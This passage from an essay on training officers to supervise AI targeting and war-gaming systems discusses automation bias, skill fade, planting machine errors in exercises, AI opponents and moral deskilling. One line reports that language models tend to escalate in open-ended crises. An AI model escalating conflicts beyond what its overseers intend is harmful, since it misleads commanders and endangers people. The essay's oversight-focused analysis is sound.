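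Later research suggests that pilots' mental skills fade faster than their manual ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Most of a targeting officer's work is closer to those mental tasks than to flying by hand.

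### What supervisors have to learn

Someone who supervises a machine that aims a gun has to learn four things besides the gun itself, starting with the conditions in which the machine fails. Trainers could test this by showing an officer a series of images and asking, before revealing the software's answer to each, whether it will be right. An officer whose predictions are no better than chance doesn't yet know when to rely on the software.

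Supervisors must also state intent and limits precisely. An officer who orders a machine to "attack vehicles near the bridge" has to specify which vehicles, how near and until what time. A simulator could carry out the order literally and then show the officer any unintended targets it hit, such as a school bus.

Knowing when to distrust a particular recommendation is a different skill from knowing how reliable the software is on average. Warning signs include old information, sources that copy one another, and conditions unlike those in testing.

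Finally, crews need to know what the machine will do on its own if the enemy jams the link or destroys the server, and how to do enough of its job by hand to keep fighting.

### Practising with wrong advice

One way to teach people that a machine can fail is to let them experience its failures during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which no alarm sounded, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later relied less on the alarm and made fewer errors of omission, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis.

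The participants seem to have learned about the particular failure they met, but little about failure in general. If that holds for targeting, a crew that has practised finding launchers the software missed may still accept a crane truck the software has labelled a launcher. Trainers would have to plant both kinds of error. The study was small and did not involve weapons, but it tested the training method directly, which few studies do.

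Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting the system. If one in five recommendations in an exercise is wrong, officers may learn to reject a program that is normally wrong one time in 200. Trainers can tell officers that the exercise contains far more errors than normal, but would need to check afterwards that the officers still accept good advice.

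*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. Training would still be worthwhile if it reduced errors, but it can't replace independent sources and enough reviewers.

In a war game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, a team planning for the Pacific asked an AI system called Donovan, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players noticed this about 30 minutes into play, and even then one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, and the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

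Wilcox and Metcalf want instructors to make models fail in front of students before anyone uses them for real planning, and they want planners to think a problem through before consulting the model. Their evidence is anecdotal, as they acknowledge, and nobody compared teams that had seen the model fail with teams that hadn't.

They also argue that such models can't reason about unprecedented situations. Their example is an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which students responding to a Chinese cyberattack forgot about Taiwan and the AI didn't remind them. But the students missed it too, and one exercise with an old model can't show what machines will never be able to do.

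### Practising without the machine, and with it

In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues tested what happens when people lose a decision aid. People who had worked with the aid's predictions developed weaker skills of their own, and this showed only when the experimenters took the aid away. Those who had trusted the predictions most blindly had the largest drop. A force that never switches its software off in training could therefore have the same weakness without knowing it.

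Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. In a headquarters, an officer could work up three targets a week from the original intelligence and then compare the results with the software's. At half an hour each, that would take 90 minutes a week, but the studies don't show whether that is enough to keep the skill.

Crews also have to practise with the machines they will use. Johnson, Demir and colleagues, in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, compared two training methods using 30 teams that flew a simulated drone with a simulated autonomous agent. In the first, the agent set an example by passing on information at the right time. This was associated with better communication throughout the team and performance when equipment failed. The second emphasised the agent's shortcomings. It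 seemed to give people realistic expectations and maintain their trust, but those teams performed no better than teams without special training.

So knowing that a machine has faults may not be enough to work well with it. The experiment took place in a laboratory, and its teams looked for things to photograph, not to attack. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues studied armed robots in live-fire gunnery at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. They recorded the crews' performance and trust, but they aimed to assess what crews and vehicles could do together, not to compare training methods.

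The US Army now sends some of this training out to the schools. An article in War on the Rocks describes mobile teams of instructors, programme managers and vendors at Fort Gordon and Fort Sill, who teach soldiers to operate new systems and fit them into existing formations. Vendors know their products best but have little reason to dwell on the products' faults, so it would help if someone else chose the failures soldiers practise handling.

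### AI opponents in war games

War games let officers practice decisions they rarely face in peacetime, but they are expensive. A group of players normally gets one or two runs, according to Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an essay by a wargaming practitioner. AI can now draft scenarios, play a decent but imperfect enemy and write a first report. It can also run a scenario thousands of times before the players sit down. A cheap AI opponent would also let an officer try the same decision again the next day, providing the repetition with feedback that Bainbridge thought people need.

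The US military is trying out training against AI in a tournament called Mindgame. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that selected Marines and other service members would play against an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. They would also get a tool based on a large language model to help them review their games. Because tournament results only show who wins, finding out whether players become better commanders would require testing them before and after, along with a similar group that trained against people.

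In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) expect AI opponents to make young officers more adaptable, creative and confident. They also call for instructor training and continuing evaluation, which would help show whether officers gain skill as well as confidence.

The choice of AI opponent can affect what officers learn in training. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that a German research project simulated about 5,000 fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels, and that tactics from large language models usually lost to tactics from specialised AI agents. The project was not a training course, but it suggests that officers who train against a general chatbot may be facing a weak opponent. Jacquelyn Schneider explains in the podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026) that language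 models also tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended. An officer who plays many crises against such a model may come to expect escalation from a real opponent who would have backed down.

Much less is public about Chinese training. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a college of China's National Defence University had built an AI commander for virtual war games and kept it in the laboratory. Nichols wrote in August 2026 that China's military was testing whether AI could replace commanders whom its leader no longer trusted, but gave no details. Lacey mentions a Chinese announcement that one soldier could control 200 drones. None of these accounts describes a course for the officers who would supervise such systems, so it's hard to compare China's training with America's.

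Marine Corps University has begun using a simpler simulator, the video game Call of Duty, to improve thinking and decisions under pressure (Terrill, 2026, *Inside the Marine Corps’ Call of Duty training experiment*). In *AI‑Driven Simulation For Officer Training*, Katsarov (2026) wants AI-driven simulations to expose cadets to uncertainty and to the legal and ethical questions that autonomous systems raise.

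Bainbridge's rule of thumb is that a primitive simulator can teach a system's basic behavior, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. Neither can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for the unexpected has to teach general strategies, such as stopping the system and going back to the original evidence, instead of a set response to each fault.

### What should officers study?

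Nichols wants officers to learn by commanding AI agents. He proposes giving about six officers each a unit of software agents and ten people to lead on real missions for a year. The people would include a lawyer, a technical certifying officer and five noncommissioned officers. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of physical force. They would record every order and human intervention, and the Pentagon would evaluate how they coped when communications failed.

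This is a sensible way to find out what such units can do, but it has a gap as a model for training. Nichols learned mission command while leading people, as an enlisted airman, a noncommissioned officer and then a junior officer. His success with agents is therefore weak evidence that a lieutenant who starts with agents would learn the same things.

Lacey wants officers to study war more deeply, partly because the decisive battles would be over before anyone could learn from experience. Officers would also need enough AI literacy to write a commander's intent that a machine can't misinterpret. Lacey thinks this "last order" could run to tens of thousands of pages, because it would have to include the moral limits that earlier plans left to human commanders. At two minutes a page, reading 20,000 pages would take 83 eight-hour days. No commander could remember all of it, so the commander would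 rely on a staff, and on the AI that helped write the order, to know what it said.

The U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* describes a spring 2026 elective at Fort Leavenworth in which 130 students built AI agents to solve problems for their next units. The article compares this to soldiers learning to take a rifle apart. Building an agent probably teaches students something about how it fails, but finishing one doesn't show that they could spot a flawed plan from an agent someone else built.

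The strongest worry is about new officers. A lieutenant learns partly by drafting orders, comparing routes and having a major find the mistakes. If software drafts the orders, the lieutenant saves time but loses that practice. *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, studied 131 officer specialties and found that existing AI tools could heavily affect up to 64% of the daily workload in some of them.

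The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for the ability to take in a whole situation at a glance. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that this ability grows through practice and that AI erodes it, partly because people defer to the software and partly because widespread use of the same models leaves fewer people who see a problem differently.

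A small incident reported in Stenson's *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force* supports part of their case. An AI tool used an outdated manual to write a question for a test on Army doctrine, and the person creating the test caught the error only because he or she was an expert on the topic. Someone who joins the Army in 2026 may command a battalion in the early 2040s, when most of the officers who learned the work without such tools will have left.

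*What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, 2026) proposes that commanders draw a "competence line" by deciding which tasks to give to machines, which to share with them and which soldiers must be able to do unaided, and then train and test soldiers accordingly. This is better than banning the tools from classrooms or letting students use them for everything. The line is hard to draw because soldiers may learn a skill they still need by doing tasks that would be given to machines. For example, a commander might reasonably hand route planning to a machine and keep judgement about risk, then find that lieutenants used to learn about risk by planning routes.

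### Can people lose the skill of deciding when to kill?

*The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) extends the argument to morality. Vallor follows Aristotle in treating virtues as habits. People become honest by practicing telling the truth, at first with guidance, until they can judge whom to tell, when and how. Soldiers likewise learn restraint by making decisions about force and seeing the results. If machines make those decisions, soldiers may lose this skill or never learn it, which Vallor calls moral deskilling.

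Keeping a person on the loop doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor who approves or vetoes attacks uses a narrower set of skills than someone who decides whether to attack. To judge such decisions well, the supervisor needs experience of making them. Vallor gives the example of an algorithm, developed at West Point to rank targets in a terrorist network, that tended to rank mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. An officer who only passed its choices down the chain of command would learn little about whom it is right to kill.

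Vallor thinks this would be a loss even if machines made better choices, because moral skill has value in itself and connects soldiers to the society they fight for. Many people would accept the loss if far fewer civilians died. Vallor agrees that those lives count, but denies that they settle the matter. The practical argument for keeping moral skill is easier to accept. Somebody still has to set the limits, notice when they no longer fit and refuse an unlawful order, and that person needs good judgement.

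Practice with lethal decisions is also rare and dangerous. Ramos's platoon fired on the wrong location in Afghanistan, and two Rangers were wounded. When he heard about the error by radio, he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his own. Few lessons could be stronger, but no army would choose to teach that way. Simulators are the obvious substitute. Vallor doubts that they have enough "moral gravity" to produce real virtue. That may be true, but they could still teach people to look for civilians.

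Hovd (2023) argues in *Tools of war and virtue* that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stunting individual character. On that view, ethics classes for officers would do little good in a headquarters that gave them 20 seconds for each target.

The main reply to Vallor is that machines can free time for judgement. Software that watches the video gives the officer time to ask who lives in the building. Vallor accepts this is possible, and suggests using AI to point out morally important features of a battlefield or to give soldiers feedback on their habits. Vallor's later paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, also allows for gains in moral skill but argues that market and cultural forces don't currently favour them.

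Evidence from aviation is mixed. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot planned in more depth during aircraft emergencies, apparently because they no longer had to fly by hand, but in less depth during abnormal environmental conditions, which the autopilot was handling. In Casner's experiment, pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at the mental tasks. Free time helps only if people spend it on the problem, and a headquarters may use it to approve more targets instead.

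An army could test this by randomly assigning 300 new lieutenants to three groups for two years of targeting exercises. One group would work by hand and another with software. The third would also use the software, but would spend the time it saved on difficult cases with an instructor. All three would then judge the same new cases unaided, including some in which the right decision is to hold fire. If the second group did worse than the first, that would support Vallor. If the third did best, that would support the reply, but only for forces that set aside the saved time for such practice. Logs from real headquarters could show whether any do, by recording how much of the saved time officers spend reading the evidence.
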